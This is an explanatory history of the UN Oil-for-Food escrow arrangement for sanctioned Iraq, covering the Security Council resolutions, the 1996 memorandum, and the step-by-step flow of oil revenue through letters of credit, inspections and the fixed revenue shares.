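# The Oil-for-Food escrow account: controlling a sanctioned state's revenue, and what it suggests for AI agreements

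## 1990–1996: the embargo on Iraq and the agreement on a UN account for its oil money

Under the Oil-for-Food Programme, Iraq sold oil abroad from December 1996 to March 2003 while under a United Nations trade embargo, but the proceeds did not go to its government. Foreign buyers paid into an account that the UN controlled. The UN used the money to buy food, medicine and other civilian goods for Iraqis, to compensate victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and to cover its own costs, including weapons inspections. Sales came to more than $64 billion. *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (Volcker, Goldstone and Pieth, 2005) is the fullest history of the programme. The three men led an independent inquiry that Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed in 2004 after allegations of corruption, and their staff interviewed more than 1,100 people.

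### The embargo and the condition for ending it

On 2 August 1990 Iraq, ruled by Saddam Hussein, invaded and occupied Kuwait, a small oil state to its south. Four days later the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 661, which banned most trade and financial dealings with Iraq. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten elected for two-year terms. The UN Charter requires every UN member state to carry out the Council's decisions, so Iraq lost its lawful oil market almost immediately.

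The Council created the 661 Committee, on which every Council state had a seat, to oversee the sanctions. The committee soon chose to make every decision by unanimous consent, so any one of fifteen governments could block a decision. Volcker and colleagues note that its minutes do not make clear why it chose this rule. The chairman, an ambassador from one of the elected members, had little power of his own, and the five permanent members dominated the proceedings. The rules did not oblige the committee to act on reported breaches of the sanctions. These weaknesses mattered less in the early 1990s than later, because the committee at first mostly handled notifications and requests for exemptions, such as donations of food. The Oil-for-Food Programme then gave it the job of reviewing billions of dollars' worth of contracts under the same consensus rule.

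A military coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991. The Council kept the embargo but gave it a new purpose, which was to make Iraq disarm. Resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, required Iraq to accept the inspection and destruction of its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and of certain ballistic missiles, and a new UN body, the Special Commission (UNSCOM), would verify the work. Paragraph 22 set the condition for lifting the ban on Iraqi oil sales. Volcker and colleagues describe it broadly, saying the ban would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had met all its applicable obligations. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, a background report for the US Congress last updated in January 2007, gives a narrower version, in which the ban would end once Iraq had fully complied with the UN's efforts to end its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Both versions required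 disarmament, and neither account mentions an intermediate stage at which Iraq could resume part of its oil trade.

Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who ran the Special Commission until 1997, expected Iraq to give up its weapons quickly. He thought that only remnants were left and that Baghdad would gladly surrender them to regain its oil income. He told the inquiry that Iraq instead "decided to take the slow road". Its officials resisted disclosure, and conversations about weapons kept turning to what would satisfy paragraph 22.

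Meanwhile, Iraqis were going hungry. Resolution 687 exempted food, medicine and health supplies from the embargo, but Iraq lacked the money to import enough of them. The Congressional Research Service reports that living conditions deteriorated sharply between 1991 and 1995 on virtually every accepted indicator, including infant and child mortality and calorie intake.

### Controlling goods and controlling money

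A goods control is a rule on which items may enter a country, regardless of who pays for them, such as the embargo's exemption for food and medicine. Under revenue control, the state still earns money from exports, but someone else holds the money and decides what it can be spent on.

Controls on goods and controls on revenue fail in different ways. Officials who control goods have to judge every item correctly, including the civilian pump that could also serve a weapons plant, and a government with cash can still buy from smugglers. Under revenue control, the government never holds the money, so it cannot spend it on missiles even if a seller is willing. But revenue control reaches only the money that passes through it, and Iraq had other money from the start. The Congressional Research Service records that Iraq sold oil to some of its neighbours between 1991 and 1995, in violation of the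 sanctions and with the knowledge of governments on the 661 Committee.

Two ordinary commercial tools make it practical to control a state's revenue. In an escrow account, a third party holds money and pays it out only when agreed conditions are met. A house buyer's deposit often sits in one until the sale goes through, so the seller knows that the money exists and the buyer knows that the seller does not have it yet. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents specified documents, such as a shipping record and an inspection certificate. The bank checks the documents but not the goods, so whoever writes the list of documents decides what has to happen before the seller is paid.

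For Iraq, the Council eventually combined both kinds of control. Diplomats on the 661 Committee kept reviewing what could be shipped, and the oil money went into a UN account that Saddam Hussein could not spend from freely. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, wrote in an analysis of the 1996 negotiations that the key issue was who controlled the money, since Saddam would rather have spent it on things such as arms. Iraq took almost five years to agree to this arrangement.

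### The offer of 1991 and Iraq's refusal

The idea of letting Iraq sell some oil came up within months of the war. Prince Sadruddin Aga Khan, the Secretary-General's delegate for humanitarian aid in Iraq, visited in June 1991 and called for rapid agreement on a way to use Iraq's own resources for its civilians' essential needs. A month later Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar reported that selling some of its oil was the most obvious way for Iraq to pay for the weapons inspections, whose full cost it owed. So from the beginning, both Iraqi civilians and those to whom Iraq owed money under the Council's resolutions had a claim on the proceeds.

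The Oil & Gas Journal's *U.N. Issue* (1991) described informal Council talks on a one-time oil sale of $2.4 billion, which the United States and Britain opposed, arguing that Iraq had enough foreign currency and gold to buy its own food and medicine for some time. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 706 (1991)* (1991), adopted on 15 August, looks like a compromise with that view. It capped the sale at $1.6 billion over six months and required Iraq to submit a statement of its gold and foreign currency reserves on the first day of every month.

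This plan already contained much of the later mechanism. States could permit imports of Iraqi oil if the 661 Committee approved each purchase. The buyer had to pay the full amount directly into an escrow account administered by the Secretary-General. The committee would then release the money in three equal portions of roughly $530 million, each by a separate decision. Part of the money would buy food, medicine and essential civilian supplies under a scheme that the Council had to approve, with UN monitoring in every region of the country. Another part would go to the Compensation Commission, the UN body that decided and paid claims for losses from the invasion, and to the weapons inspections, the return of stolen Kuwaiti property and half the cost of marking the border.

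Five weeks later the Council filled in the details in *Security Council resolution 712 (1991)*, which passed by thirteen votes to one (Cuba), with Yemen abstaining. The resolution gave the escrow account the same legal immunity as the UN and protected the oil from seizure for as long as Iraq owned it. Outside donors could pay into a sub-account that was exempt from the deductions for compensation and inspections. The Council's procedures for the scheme were more intrusive, placing UN agents inside the State Oil Marketing Organization (SOMO), the government body that sold Iraq's oil, to check its contracts.

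Iraq never took up the offer. At the first formal talks, in Vienna in January 1992, its delegation claimed that Iraq had already satisfied paragraph 22 and should face no sanctions. It then pressed for things that the resolutions did not allow: a second export outlet, money to cover the cost of producing and transporting the oil, and permission to import spare parts for the oil industry. Talks in March and June produced no agreement. In July the foreign minister, Ahmad Hussein, wrote to the new Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, that the conditions were meant to "strip the people of Iraq of sovereignty". When talks resumed in New York in July 1993, Iraq objected to having to export through a pipeline in Turkey, to the ceiling on sales, to UN distribution of goods in the north of the country and to UN inspectors in SOMO's offices. The two sides had drafted a memorandum by the time the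 Iraqi delegation suddenly went home "for consultations".

Volcker and colleagues call sovereignty the ostensible reason for Iraq's refusal. They argue that Iraq's leaders wanted the embargo gone entirely and feared that a relief scheme would reduce the pressure on the Council to lift it. The foreign minister's letter supports this, because it also attacked oil-for-food as a trick to make the world believe that the embargo had eased. Still, the complaint about sovereignty had substance. Under the 1991 terms, foreign officials would have read contracts in Iraq's own oil company, diplomats would have approved each purchase, and the government would have had to disclose its reserves every month. Looser terms could address that complaint but not the fear that relief would prolong the embargo.

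Money already outside Iraq was easier to control, because the Council could instruct the governments of the countries that held it. On 2 October 1992, less than three months after the letter, the Council adopted Resolution 778, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*, required the transfer of foreign-held funds from Iraqi oil sales to a UN escrow account. That earlier account also took in donations, and it paid for UN operations in Iraq, some relief and some compensation. The Council had no comparable way to make Iraq pump oil, so control over future revenue depended on terms that Baghdad would sign.

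### Resolution 986

By early 1995 support for the sanctions was eroding, and some Council members were inclined to cut them back significantly. According to Volcker and colleagues, the United States and other members responded with a new oil-for-food resolution that they hoped Iraq would be more willing to accept. The United States sponsored it with Argentina, Oman, Rwanda and the United Kingdom (UN Security Council, 1995). The Council adopted it unanimously on 14 April 1995.

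The UN Security Council's *Iraq, U.N. Doc. S/RES/986 (1995)* (1995) deals mostly with money. Paragraph 1 allowed sales of up to $1 billion every 90 days, or $2 billion over an initial 180 days, a quarter more than the Council had allowed in 1991. Each purchase still needed the 661 Committee's approval. The application had to include the Iraqi government's endorsement, a price at "fair market value" and details of a letter of credit payable to the escrow account, and the buyer had to pay the full amount directly into that account. Paragraph 2 let Turkey import additional oil, above the $1 billion limit, to cover the fees for its pipeline.

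Paragraph 7 asked the Secretary-General to set up the account, have independent accountants audit it, and keep Iraq's government "fully informed". Paragraph 8 listed what the money was for. It would mainly pay for medicine, food and essential civilian supplies, on three conditions: Iraq had to request the goods, Iraq had to guarantee their fair distribution under a plan approved by the Secretary-General, and the Secretary-General had to receive authenticated confirmation that they had arrived. A further $130–150 million every 90 days would go to a UN relief programme in the three northern provinces, which Kurdish authorities controlled, and a fixed percentage would go to compensation. The account would also pay the UN's costs, the running costs of the Special Commission, certain expenses of the oil trade, and up to $10 million every 90 days towards repaying the states that had put funds into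 the account under Resolution 778.

Nothing on the list is a payment to the Iraqi government. The clause on oil-trade expenses excludes any payable inside Iraq, where the regime might have collected them in hard currency. Paragraphs 14 and 15 make the account immune from legal seizure, along with the oil while Iraq owned it. Iraq had large foreign debts, which paragraph 17 expressly preserves. Without the immunity, a creditor with a court order might have seized a cargo or money meant for food.

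The new terms intruded less than those of 1991, and the memorandum by which Iraq and the UN put them into effect in 1996 loosened them again:

| | Resolutions 706 and 712 (1991) | Resolution 986 (1995) and the memorandum (1996) |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on sales | $1.6 billion over six months | $1 billion every 90 days |
| Renewal | No promise | The Council intends to consider it "favourably" if the scheme works |
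| Release of money | Three portions, each by a 661 Committee decision | Contract by contract |
| Checks on oil contracts | UN agents inside SOMO | Copies to the 661 Committee; monthly export reports from SOMO |
| Plan for civilian goods | The Council approves a scheme | Iraq writes the plan; the Secretary-General approves it |
| Iraq's reserves | Monthly statement | No such clause |

### The memorandum of 20 May 1996

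Iraq at first rejected Resolution 986. In the summer of 1995, General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected and disclosed illicit weapons programmes. The Council indefinitely postponed any easing of the sanctions, and Iraq lost its reason to hold out for their removal. Volcker and colleagues attribute Iraq's change of mind mainly to the defection, along with the worsening economy. The Congressional Research Service stresses the regime's fear of unrest as living standards fell. These explanations are compatible, because hardship at home made it harder for the regime to keep waiting once the defection had ended its hope that the sanctions would be lifted.

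Iraq's UN ambassador announced on 16 January 1996 that his government was ready to talk, and negotiations began on 6 February. Over some fifty meetings, the two delegations dealt mostly with technical detail. Boutros-Ghali had told his staff to take a "flexible" line and to keep the talks confidential, so that Council members could not obstruct or "micro-manage" them. The United States and Britain nonetheless saw a late draft, and their amendments moved decisions from Baghdad to the Secretary-General or the 661 Committee but did not change the basic design.

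Iraq also tried to buy a better result. The inquiry found that in late 1995, with Saddam Hussein's approval, Iraqi ministers arranged to pay Samir Vincent, an Iraqi-born American businessman, at least $13.5 million, on the understanding that part of it would go to Boutros-Ghali. Well over $1 million reached Vincent and a Korean lobbyist, Tongsun Park, in 1996. The inquiry found no evidence that the Secretary-General received or agreed to receive any of it, or that he knew of the payments, and he denied ever being offered any.

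Boutros-Ghali sent the Council the text of the agreement on the day it was signed (*Letter dated 20 May 1996 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President*, 1996). Both parties called it exceptional and temporary, and agreed that it would "in no way create a precedent". Several clauses settled who would decide about the money.

Under paragraph 12, the Secretary-General would select a major international bank "after consultations with the Government of Iraq", negotiate the terms himself, and open the United Nations Iraq Account there. In Resolution 986, the Council had asked him only to keep Iraq informed. Iraq could now give its views on the choice but not veto it, and the Secretary-General chose the French bank BNP. In the United Nations' *Press Briefing by UN Legal Counsel on 'Oil-for-Food' Agreement* (1996), Hans Corell, the UN's chief lawyer, who signed the agreement for the UN,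 called the consultation natural but insisted that the choice remained the Secretary-General's. Iraq could also name a senior banker to deal with the UN on the account, and it would receive the reports of the UN's external auditors.

Under paragraph 17 and Annex II, the 661 Committee had to approve each oil export. The buyer's bank had to issue an irrevocable letter of credit, with a compulsory clause directing the proceeds to the account. Iraq or SOMO had to endorse each application, and could do so by sending in a copy of its contract with the buyer, so no sale could go ahead unless Iraq accepted the buyer.

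Purchases followed the same pattern in central and southern Iraq. Under paragraph 21, the government would "contract directly with suppliers". The supplier's government would submit the contract to the 661 Committee, and the account could pay only for items listed in Iraq's distribution plan, unless the committee made an exception. Under paragraph 24, once the committee had acted, the Central Bank of Iraq would ask the bank holding the account to open a letter of credit for the supplier, which the UN Secretariat had to approve. Paragraph 25 barred payment until independent inspection agents had confirmed that the goods were in Iraq. The UN accepted no liability for what Iraq bought. In the three northern provinces, the UN's relief programme determined the needs and distributed the goods, and Iraq's government made bulk purchases there only where that suited the programme.

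Iraq's largest gain was the right to choose its buyers and suppliers, though part of that right predated the talks. Resolution 986 already required Iraq to endorse every oil application and request every shipment of goods, and even under the 1991 procedures SOMO was to sign the sales contracts, with UN agents working closely alongside it. The 1996 negotiators kept Iraq's right to choose and removed the agents. Volcker and colleagues explain that the design assumed sales would take place at fair market value. If a barrel sells for its market value, it hardly matters who buys it. If the official price falls below the market, or a supplier's price rises above it, a government can sell its choice of buyer or supplier as a favour, as Iraq's later did. The inquiry concluded that the Council had left far too much initiative to the Iraqi regime. But the stricter offer had produced no account and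 no extra food from 1991 to 1995. It is hard to know whether Iraq, weaker after the defection, would have signed without this right, because neither the United States nor Britain pressed the point in its amendments.

Iraq also made a concession. In a letter he handed over at the signing, its chief negotiator, Abdul Amir Al-Anbari, wrote that producing and transporting the oil cost about $2 a barrel in foreign currency, and that Iraq ought to recover this from the sales or by exporting extra oil, but had agreed not to insist. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Accord with U.N. will allow Iraq to resume oil exports* (1996) forecast exports of up to 700,000 barrels a day for six months. At that rate, Iraq's claim would have come to about $250 million, roughly an eighth of the permitted sales. Even if the UN had granted the claim, according to the letter, the money would have stayed in the account to pay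 for spare parts and other items needed to keep the oil industry running.

### Relief with the embargo still in force

Under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, the reward for disarmament was the end of the oil embargo, not the purchases. Resolution 986 called the oil sales a "temporary measure" to meet humanitarian needs until Iraq's compliance, notably with Resolution 687, allowed the Council to take further action on the embargo. Renewal after 180 days depended on reports about whether Iraq was distributing the goods fairly and whether the procedures worked. Only one operative provision of Resolution 986 concerns weapons, and it charges the Special Commission's running costs to the account. Corell told reporters that the whole concept was a humanitarian effort to ease the effect of the sanctions. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 23 May 1996 from the President of the Security Council*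 (1996) welcomed the memorandum in similar terms.

Iraq's oil sales continued from 1998 to 2002, although no UN weapons inspectors worked in the country for most of that period. In December 1999 the Security Council abolished the ceiling on the sales. The Congressional Research Service describes that step as an incentive for Iraq to cooperate with a new inspection body, and it is the closest the Council came to using the programme as a reward. But the Council removed the ceiling without waiting for Iraq to cooperate. It did make a suspension of the embargo itself, for 120 days at a time, conditional on cooperation.

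Even if Iraq had fully disarmed, it would not have had free use of its oil money. The UN Compensation Commission (1991) drew up arrangements to keep part of the revenue control in place after the embargo for the claimants' benefit. Buyers of Iraqi oil would still have had to pay into a UN escrow account.

The account let the Council supply Iraqi civilians while keeping the embargo. Iraq's leaders had feared this, and the inquiry's evidence suggests they were right. Volcker and colleagues list the programme's contribution to the "maintenance and longevity" of the sanctions among its successes. They also credit it with maintaining minimal standards of nutrition and health.

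After the agreement was signed, the Secretary-General still had to choose the bank, appoint the inspection agents and approve Iraq's distribution plan, and the 661 Committee had to write its procedures. The paragraphs that allowed oil sales could take effect only when he reported to the Council that all this was in place. Iraq exported its first oil under the programme on 10 December 1996, and the first shipment of humanitarian goods arrived in March 1997.

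## 1996–2003: from a sale of oil to a paid shipment, step by step

From December 1996, Iraq's oil money repeatedly followed the same path. Over the life of the programme, 248 companies bought the oil and 3,614 sold goods to Iraq, according to *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), the last substantive report of Volcker's Independent Inquiry Committee. They worked under rules that the 661 Committee adopted on 8 August 1996 and that its chairman, Tono Eitel, sent to the Council in *Letter dated 8 August 1996 from the Chairman* (1996).

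Suppose a trading company buys one million barrels of Iraqi oil at $20 each, and Iraq then orders 60,000 tonnes of wheat for $10 million. These figures and all the balances in the example are invented, but the steps are the ones the UN laid down.

### Selling the oil

A company that wanted to buy oil had to register with its national authorities, and it could negotiate with the Iraqis only after its country's mission in New York had sent the UN a letter of registration. The UN's *Oil-for-food programme responsibilities*, a question-and-answer page written after the programme closed, describes this arrangement and its limits. Registration kept out any company that no government would vouch for. But the UN did not learn whether a government had turned applicants away, and it knew only the name on the contract. The inquiry's 2005 tables of participants had to include people who benefited from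 Iraqi oil allocations without holding a contract, and parties that had financed the purchases.

SOMO, Iraq's oil marketing body, proposed a pricing formula consisting of a marker crude (a widely traded oil with a published price), adjustments for quality and transport, and the dates on which the parties would read the published price. If the marker stood at $21.50 on those dates and the adjustments subtracted $1.50, the buyer in the example would owe $20 a barrel. At least four independent oil experts, called overseers, assessed whether the formula gave fair market value. The formula was then approved unless the 661 Committee objected within two business days.

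Once a formula was in place, the buyer faxed in its application, and two overseers had 24 hours to check the contract against the formula, the ceiling on sales and the payment terms. Neither overseer could share the buyer's nationality or have worked for the buyer in the previous two years. The overseers approved contracts on the committee's behalf, but any single committee member could demand a review of the whole system. The committee then had to consider each oil contract itself until the review ended.

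These checks could stop a sale if the contract price was too low. But a private agreement to pay Baghdad a little more separately would not appear in the documents, and the UN had no way to look for one.

After approval, the buyer's bank opened a letter of credit and sent it to BNP, the French bank in New York that held the main account. A letter of credit normally pays the exporter, but this one paid the main account. BNP passed the letter to the overseers, who compared it with the application. If the two matched, BNP confirmed the letter, which meant that it also promised to pay, and forwarded a copy to the Central Bank of Iraq for information only. So before a tanker loaded any oil, two banks had promised to pay the main account, and neither had promised anything to the Iraqi government.

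The overseers then notified the inspectors at the loading points, who could not authorise loading without this notice. Oil left by two routes, the pipeline to Ceyhan on Turkey's Mediterranean coast and the Mina al-Bakr terminal in the Gulf. Inspectors from Saybolt, a Dutch energy services firm, measured the quantity and quality of each cargo, reported the figures for comparison with the contract, and could halt loading if they found an irregularity.

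Saybolt's inspectors covered only these outlets. According to the Congressional Research Service, the firm's contract did not require it to police other oil exports, or even to ensure that Iraq used only the approved routes. The checks at the terminals also depended on the inspectors' honesty. The inquiry's October 2005 report describes the bribery of a Saybolt inspector in a scheme to load extra oil onto a tanker, the Essex.

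When the buyer in the example pays, $20 million enters the main account. About $9.4 million soon moves to the accounts at JP Morgan that funded compensation, relief in the north and UN costs. About $10.6 million stays in the main account to buy goods for central and southern Iraq. Each week the Secretary-General sent the 661 Committee and the Iraqi government a statement of the account and an outline of expected payments in and out. Iraq could therefore track the money closely, though it could not withdraw any.

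### Ordering the wheat

The wheat had to be in Iraq's distribution plan, which covered six months at a time. The Secretary-General approved the first plan on 17 July 1996. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization reported that August that the plan set aside $805 million for food and would raise the monthly flour ration by 2 kilograms, to 9 kilograms. Because the plan listed the goods to be bought, Iraq could not openly spend the money on, say, a presidential palace. Iraq chose the wheat supplier, which the list did not specify.

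The supplier's government sent the signed contract to New York. Under the 1996 rules, experts in the UN Secretariat examined the "details of price and value", checked the goods against the list, and used the account's weekly statements to see whether there was money for the contract. They reported to the 661 Committee, whose members had two business days to object to a contract for food or medicine and seven days for other civilian goods. If nobody objected, the committee informed the parties in writing that the exporter was "eligible for payment" from the account.

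This letter separated control of money from control of goods. Resolution 687 had exempted food from the embargo, so the committee could not stop the wheat from going to Iraq. If it found the contract out of order, it could only refuse payment from the account, and under Eitel's rules the food could then "be shipped anyway if the exporter so desires". For pumps or trucks, the committee decided both whether the goods could go and whether the account would pay. Refusing payment could still hinder a food sale, which the goods control could not do, because the exporter then had to find another payer.

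The UN later moved much of this work away from the committee. The UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Compendium of Procedures for the Processing of Applications* describes the system as it stood after December 2002. The office, which ran the programme, took up to ten working days to register an application. Weapons experts then had ten working days to check it for military or dual-use items, and it counted as approved if they did not respond in time. The committee considered only the items they flagged. The office issued the letter of eligibility, but only if the account had the funds.

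The contract review was the main point in the cycle at which anyone checked whether the price of the goods was fair. The experts worked from documents that the supplier's government had sent. The UN office was not allowed to deal with the supplier directly, so its questions and the supplier's answers also went through the government's mission. An inflated price that got past the experts was likely to get through the rest of the cycle, because the later steps relied on other kinds of evidence.

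### The letter of credit

Once the letter of eligibility was issued, the Central Bank of Iraq applied to BNP for a letter of credit on behalf of the Iraqi buyer, in this case the government's wheat importer. The UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Procedures for Humanitarian Letters of Credit* lists what BNP had to verify before proceeding. If an item was wrong or missing, the bank returned the application through the Central Bank of Iraq.

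The credit had to be irrevocable, so that neither Iraq nor the UN could cancel the promise while the ship was at sea. It also had to be non-transferable and non-assignable, so that the supplier could not pass its right to payment to someone else. The one exception was that a supplier could assign the credit to its own bank to repay a loan taken out to buy the goods. This mattered because an exporter to Iraq could not collect its money until the goods arrived, whereas in ordinary trade an exporter can often collect once it has shipped them.

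Each credit also had to cite licence No. 10-758 from the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions. The payments needed American permission as well as the UN's because BNP issued the credits from its New York branch, which was subject to US law.

Finally, the credit had to follow UCP 500, the International Chamber of Commerce's standard rules for letters of credit, and BNP had to make sure that it could verify every condition "through the presentation of documents". For the wheat, the supplier would have to present:

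- the usual commercial papers, such as the invoice and the shipping documents;
- a copy of the letter of eligibility;
- any export licence that its government required;
- a health certificate stating that the wheat was fit for human consumption and that people in the country of origin ate it too.

BNP also needed the UN's confirmation that the wheat had reached Iraq. The UN sent this directly to the bank, so a supplier could not get paid by forging it.

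Nobody certified the price, so the bank had no document from which to judge it. The Congressional Research Service reports that Cotecna, the Swiss firm that inspected arriving goods from 1999, told investigators it had offered to certify prices and the Office of the Iraq Programme had declined. A price certificate would have fitted easily into the list of documents and added a check at the moment of payment. It might not have caught every inflated contract, since firms can shop around for favourable valuations and Iraq could have argued over quality.

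The rule against assignment depended on BNP's own staff to enforce it. In 2005 investigators for a committee of the US Congress examined the case of Al Riyadh International Flowers, a Saudi supplier. The Washington Times (2005) reported that BNP officials, on Al Riyadh's instructions, had reassigned its letter of credit to East Star Trading, a Malaysian import-export firm, so the money was going to a different company from the one the 661 Committee had approved. Everett Schenk, who headed the bank in North America, admitted "avoidable errors", according to the International Chamber of Commerce's trade news service (ICC 2005). He said that an internal inquiry had found no link between payments to third parties and corruption. The reassignment broke the payment rule, but it does not by itself show that Iraq got any of the money.

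### Collateral

After checking the application, BNP sent a copy to the UN Treasury, which managed the organisation's cash. The Treasury's approval let BNP issue the credit and set aside cash from the main account as collateral for the credit and its fees. BNP could issue a credit only if the free funds, meaning the money not already set aside for other suppliers, were enough to cover it.

The rule protected both the bank and the supplier, because BNP had promised irrevocably to pay and the money was already in the account. It also prevented Iraq from spending oil money it had not yet earned. The 1996 rules made an exception for parts needed to run the pipeline to Turkey safely, since Iraq might have to buy those before it had sold any oil. A supplier of such parts could get a credit against future oil sales, but could draw on it only when the account had enough money and the Secretariat agreed.

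The table shows the main account through the example. All figures are invented and in millions of dollars. The credit's fees are $0.1 million.

| Step | Balance | Collateral | Free funds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the oil sale | 50.0 | 46.0 | 4.0 |
| The oil buyer pays 20.0, and 9.4 goes to the other accounts | 60.6 | 46.0 | 14.6 |
| The 661 Committee finds the wheat contract eligible | 60.6 | 46.0 | 14.6 |
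| The UN Treasury approves the credit, and BNP sets aside 10.1 | 60.6 | 56.1 | 4.5 |
| The wheat arrives and inspectors confirm it | 60.6 | 56.1 | 4.5 |
| BNP pays the supplier and the fees | 50.5 | 46.0 | 4.5 |

Before the oil sale, Iraq could not have bought the wheat because only $4 million of the $50 million in the account was uncommitted. The letter of eligibility does not change the account. The money becomes unavailable when the Treasury approves the credit, although it does not leave until much later. While the wheat is at sea, the balance is still $60.6 million, but more than nine-tenths of it is already committed to suppliers. If Iraq applied that week for a $5 million credit to buy medicine, BNP would have to wait until a buyer paid for another tanker of oil.

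Had a fair price for the wheat been $9 million, every number in the table would be the same.

The real account worked the same way with far more money. Its balance at BNP had passed $1 billion by the end of 1997, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Management of the Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005). BNP required collateral for the letters of credit it issued, and under its contract with the UN, only the money above that collateral could go into longer-term investments, at BNP or elsewhere. The UN's external auditors noted that this limited how much the Treasury could move to other banks when it worried about keeping so much in one. The accounts at JP Morgan had no collateral requirement because BNP had issued no credits against them.

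The longer each purchase took, the more cash was held as collateral. Cash stayed locked up from the day BNP issued a credit until the goods had crossed the border and the paperwork had cleared, which could take a long time for machinery that a factory still had to build. When the 2003 war interrupted the programme, the UN had approved contracts for $10 billion of humanitarian goods that suppliers had not yet fulfilled. Not all of these contracts necessarily had credits by then, but those that did tied up cash in the main account. A large balance was therefore not evidence that the UN was hoarding money that Iraqis could have spent.

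### From the border to the bank

The UN Office of the Iraq Programme, in *Authentication*, advised suppliers not to ship anything until their own bank had confirmed that they held a valid letter of credit. Inspectors would still confirm the arrival of goods sent without one, but suppliers would not be paid from the account until BNP had issued it. The ICC's *Key role for LCs in Iraqi oil4food programme* describes an $8 million contract, apparently approved in December 2000, to drill 45 oil wells in northern Iraq. In February 2001 Tatneft, one of two Russian companies involved, said that work would not start until there was a letter of credit at BNP. The article adds that delays in opening credits had come up several times and could make suppliers miss the delivery dates in their contracts.

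Goods to be paid for from the account had to enter Iraq at one of four approved points: Trebil on the Jordanian border, Al Waleed on the Syrian border, Zakho on the Turkish border, or the port of Umm Qasr. A fifth, Ar'ar on the Saudi border, opened in late 2002. Each letter of eligibility named the entry point and had an expiry date. Inspectors would not confirm goods that arrived at the wrong post or after the letter had expired, which could delay payment to the supplier.

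Lloyd's Register did this work until Cotecna took over on 1 February 1999, with about 50 people at the border. Under the 1996 memorandum that Boutros-Ghali sent to the Council, the inspectors could weigh and count goods, take samples, order laboratory tests, and hold a shipment if something was seriously wrong. In practice they concentrated on the documents. *Testimony of André E. Pruniaux*, given for Cotecna, stresses that the company's contract covered only the authentication of programme goods, by "documentary control" at the border posts and the port. *Payment Information*, by the UN Office of the Iraq Programme, says that inspectors examined all the documents and then "may" examine part or all of the cargo.

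At Umm Qasr, an inspector could confirm that 60,000 tonnes had arrived, that the ship's papers matched the letter of eligibility, and, if he took a sample, that the wheat was edible. UN agents and the Iraqi trade ministry both tested food, and they rejected some shipments of rice, wheat, chickpeas and vegetable oil. A supplier whose food failed the UN's inspection was not paid. The inspectors did not cover goods brought in outside the programme, even at the same border post, so a lorry of smuggled parts could follow the wheat into Iraq without their checking it.

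The inspectors sent their report electronically to the Office of the Iraq Programme, which passed it to the UN Treasury, and BNP then received a standardised confirmation of arrival. The revised rules of 2002 gave the office and the Treasury five working days to tell the bank that goods had arrived. Suppliers, however, were advised to allow ten business days for the arrival to appear on the office's website, another ten for the confirmation to reach the bank, and up to seven more for the bank to review the papers. The process could therefore take 27 working days, or more than five weeks, after the wheat reached the port.

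When the confirmation came in, BNP invited the supplier to present its own documents. Bank staff checked these against the terms of the credit and, if everything matched, paid promptly and informed the UN Treasury. If the contract allowed delivery in instalments, BNP could pay for each one, so a first shipload of 30,000 tonnes would release $5 million and leave the other $5 million in collateral. If a document did not match, the supplier could try to correct it. In ordinary trade, a buyer who wants the goods can tell the bank to overlook a discrepancy, but here only the Secretary-General could do so, which meant an Iraqi ministry could not get a favoured supplier paid on defective papers.

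### Why the money never reached Baghdad

Iraq's central bank received copies of the oil buyers' letters of credit and applied for the letters of credit for suppliers, but it could not order a transfer to itself. The oil buyers' banks had committed to pay the main account, and BNP could pay a supplier only at its own counters in New York.

The rules also closed some less obvious ways for Iraq to get cash. Importers often ask for a performance bond, a guarantee from the supplier's bank to pay the importer if the supplier fails to deliver. The 661 Committee banned these bonds, which could otherwise have given an Iraqi ministry a claim to cash abroad. If wheat arrived short, the supplier had to pay any compensation into the main account. The Iraqi applicant paid bank charges that arose inside Iraq, and the supplier paid those that arose outside.

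Iraq still chose its buyers and suppliers, and the account gave the UN no control over what those companies did with their own money. On its question-and-answer page, the UN concedes that the regime probably used loopholes to extract illicit funds from both, but says these "did not pass through the UN". That is true of oil buyers' secret payments, which went to Iraq by another route, but it is harder to accept for goods. If a supplier agreed to charge Iraq $10 million for $9 million of wheat and hand back the difference, the extra $1 million came out of the main account, on a valid letter of credit, with every document in order.

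## 1996–2003: how the money was divided and what it bought

The UN divided each payment for Iraqi oil by fixed percentages. Resolution 986 was written for sales of $1 billion every 90 days and mostly set purposes and dollar amounts, which UN officials converted into percentages. The $130–150 million for the three northern governorates (provinces) became 13 per cent, the bottom of the range. The Compensation Commission received 30 per cent, the UN's administration of the programme 2.2 per cent and weapons inspection 0.8 per cent. About 53 per cent stayed in the main account to buy goods for central and southern Iraq.

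These shares add up to 99 per cent. The remaining 1 per cent covered repayments to states under Resolution 778, which were limited to $10 million every 90 days, or 1 per cent of $1 billion.

On 5 December 2000 the Council adopted Resolution 1330, which cut the compensation share to 25 per cent. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to paragraph 5 of resolution 1330 (2000)* (2001) lists the exact new shares. The table applies the old and new shares to $100 million of oil. The old column assumes sales at the original ceiling.

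| Purpose | UN code | Old shares ($ million) | New shares ($ million) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Goods for the centre and south (main account) | ESB | 53.0 | 59.034 |
| Three northern governorates | ESC | 13.0 | 13.000 |
| Compensation Commission | CWA | 30.0 | 25.000 |
| UN administration | ESD | 2.2 | 2.215 |
| Weapons inspection | ESE | 0.8 | 0.751 |
| Repayments under Resolution 778 | | 1.0 | no separate share |
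| Total | | 100.0 | 100.000 |

The main account gained about $6 million on every $100 million. The Compensation Commission gave up $5 million of this, and the rest came from the old leftover 1 per cent, which the UN folded into the main account's share. But six days after the report came out, the UN issued a correction stating that the repayments would resume from December 2000. Since the new shares already added up to 100 per cent, the money had to come out of one of them or be taken out before the revenue was divided. The Congressional Research Service lists the 1 per cent next to the new shares, so its figures add up to 101 per cent.

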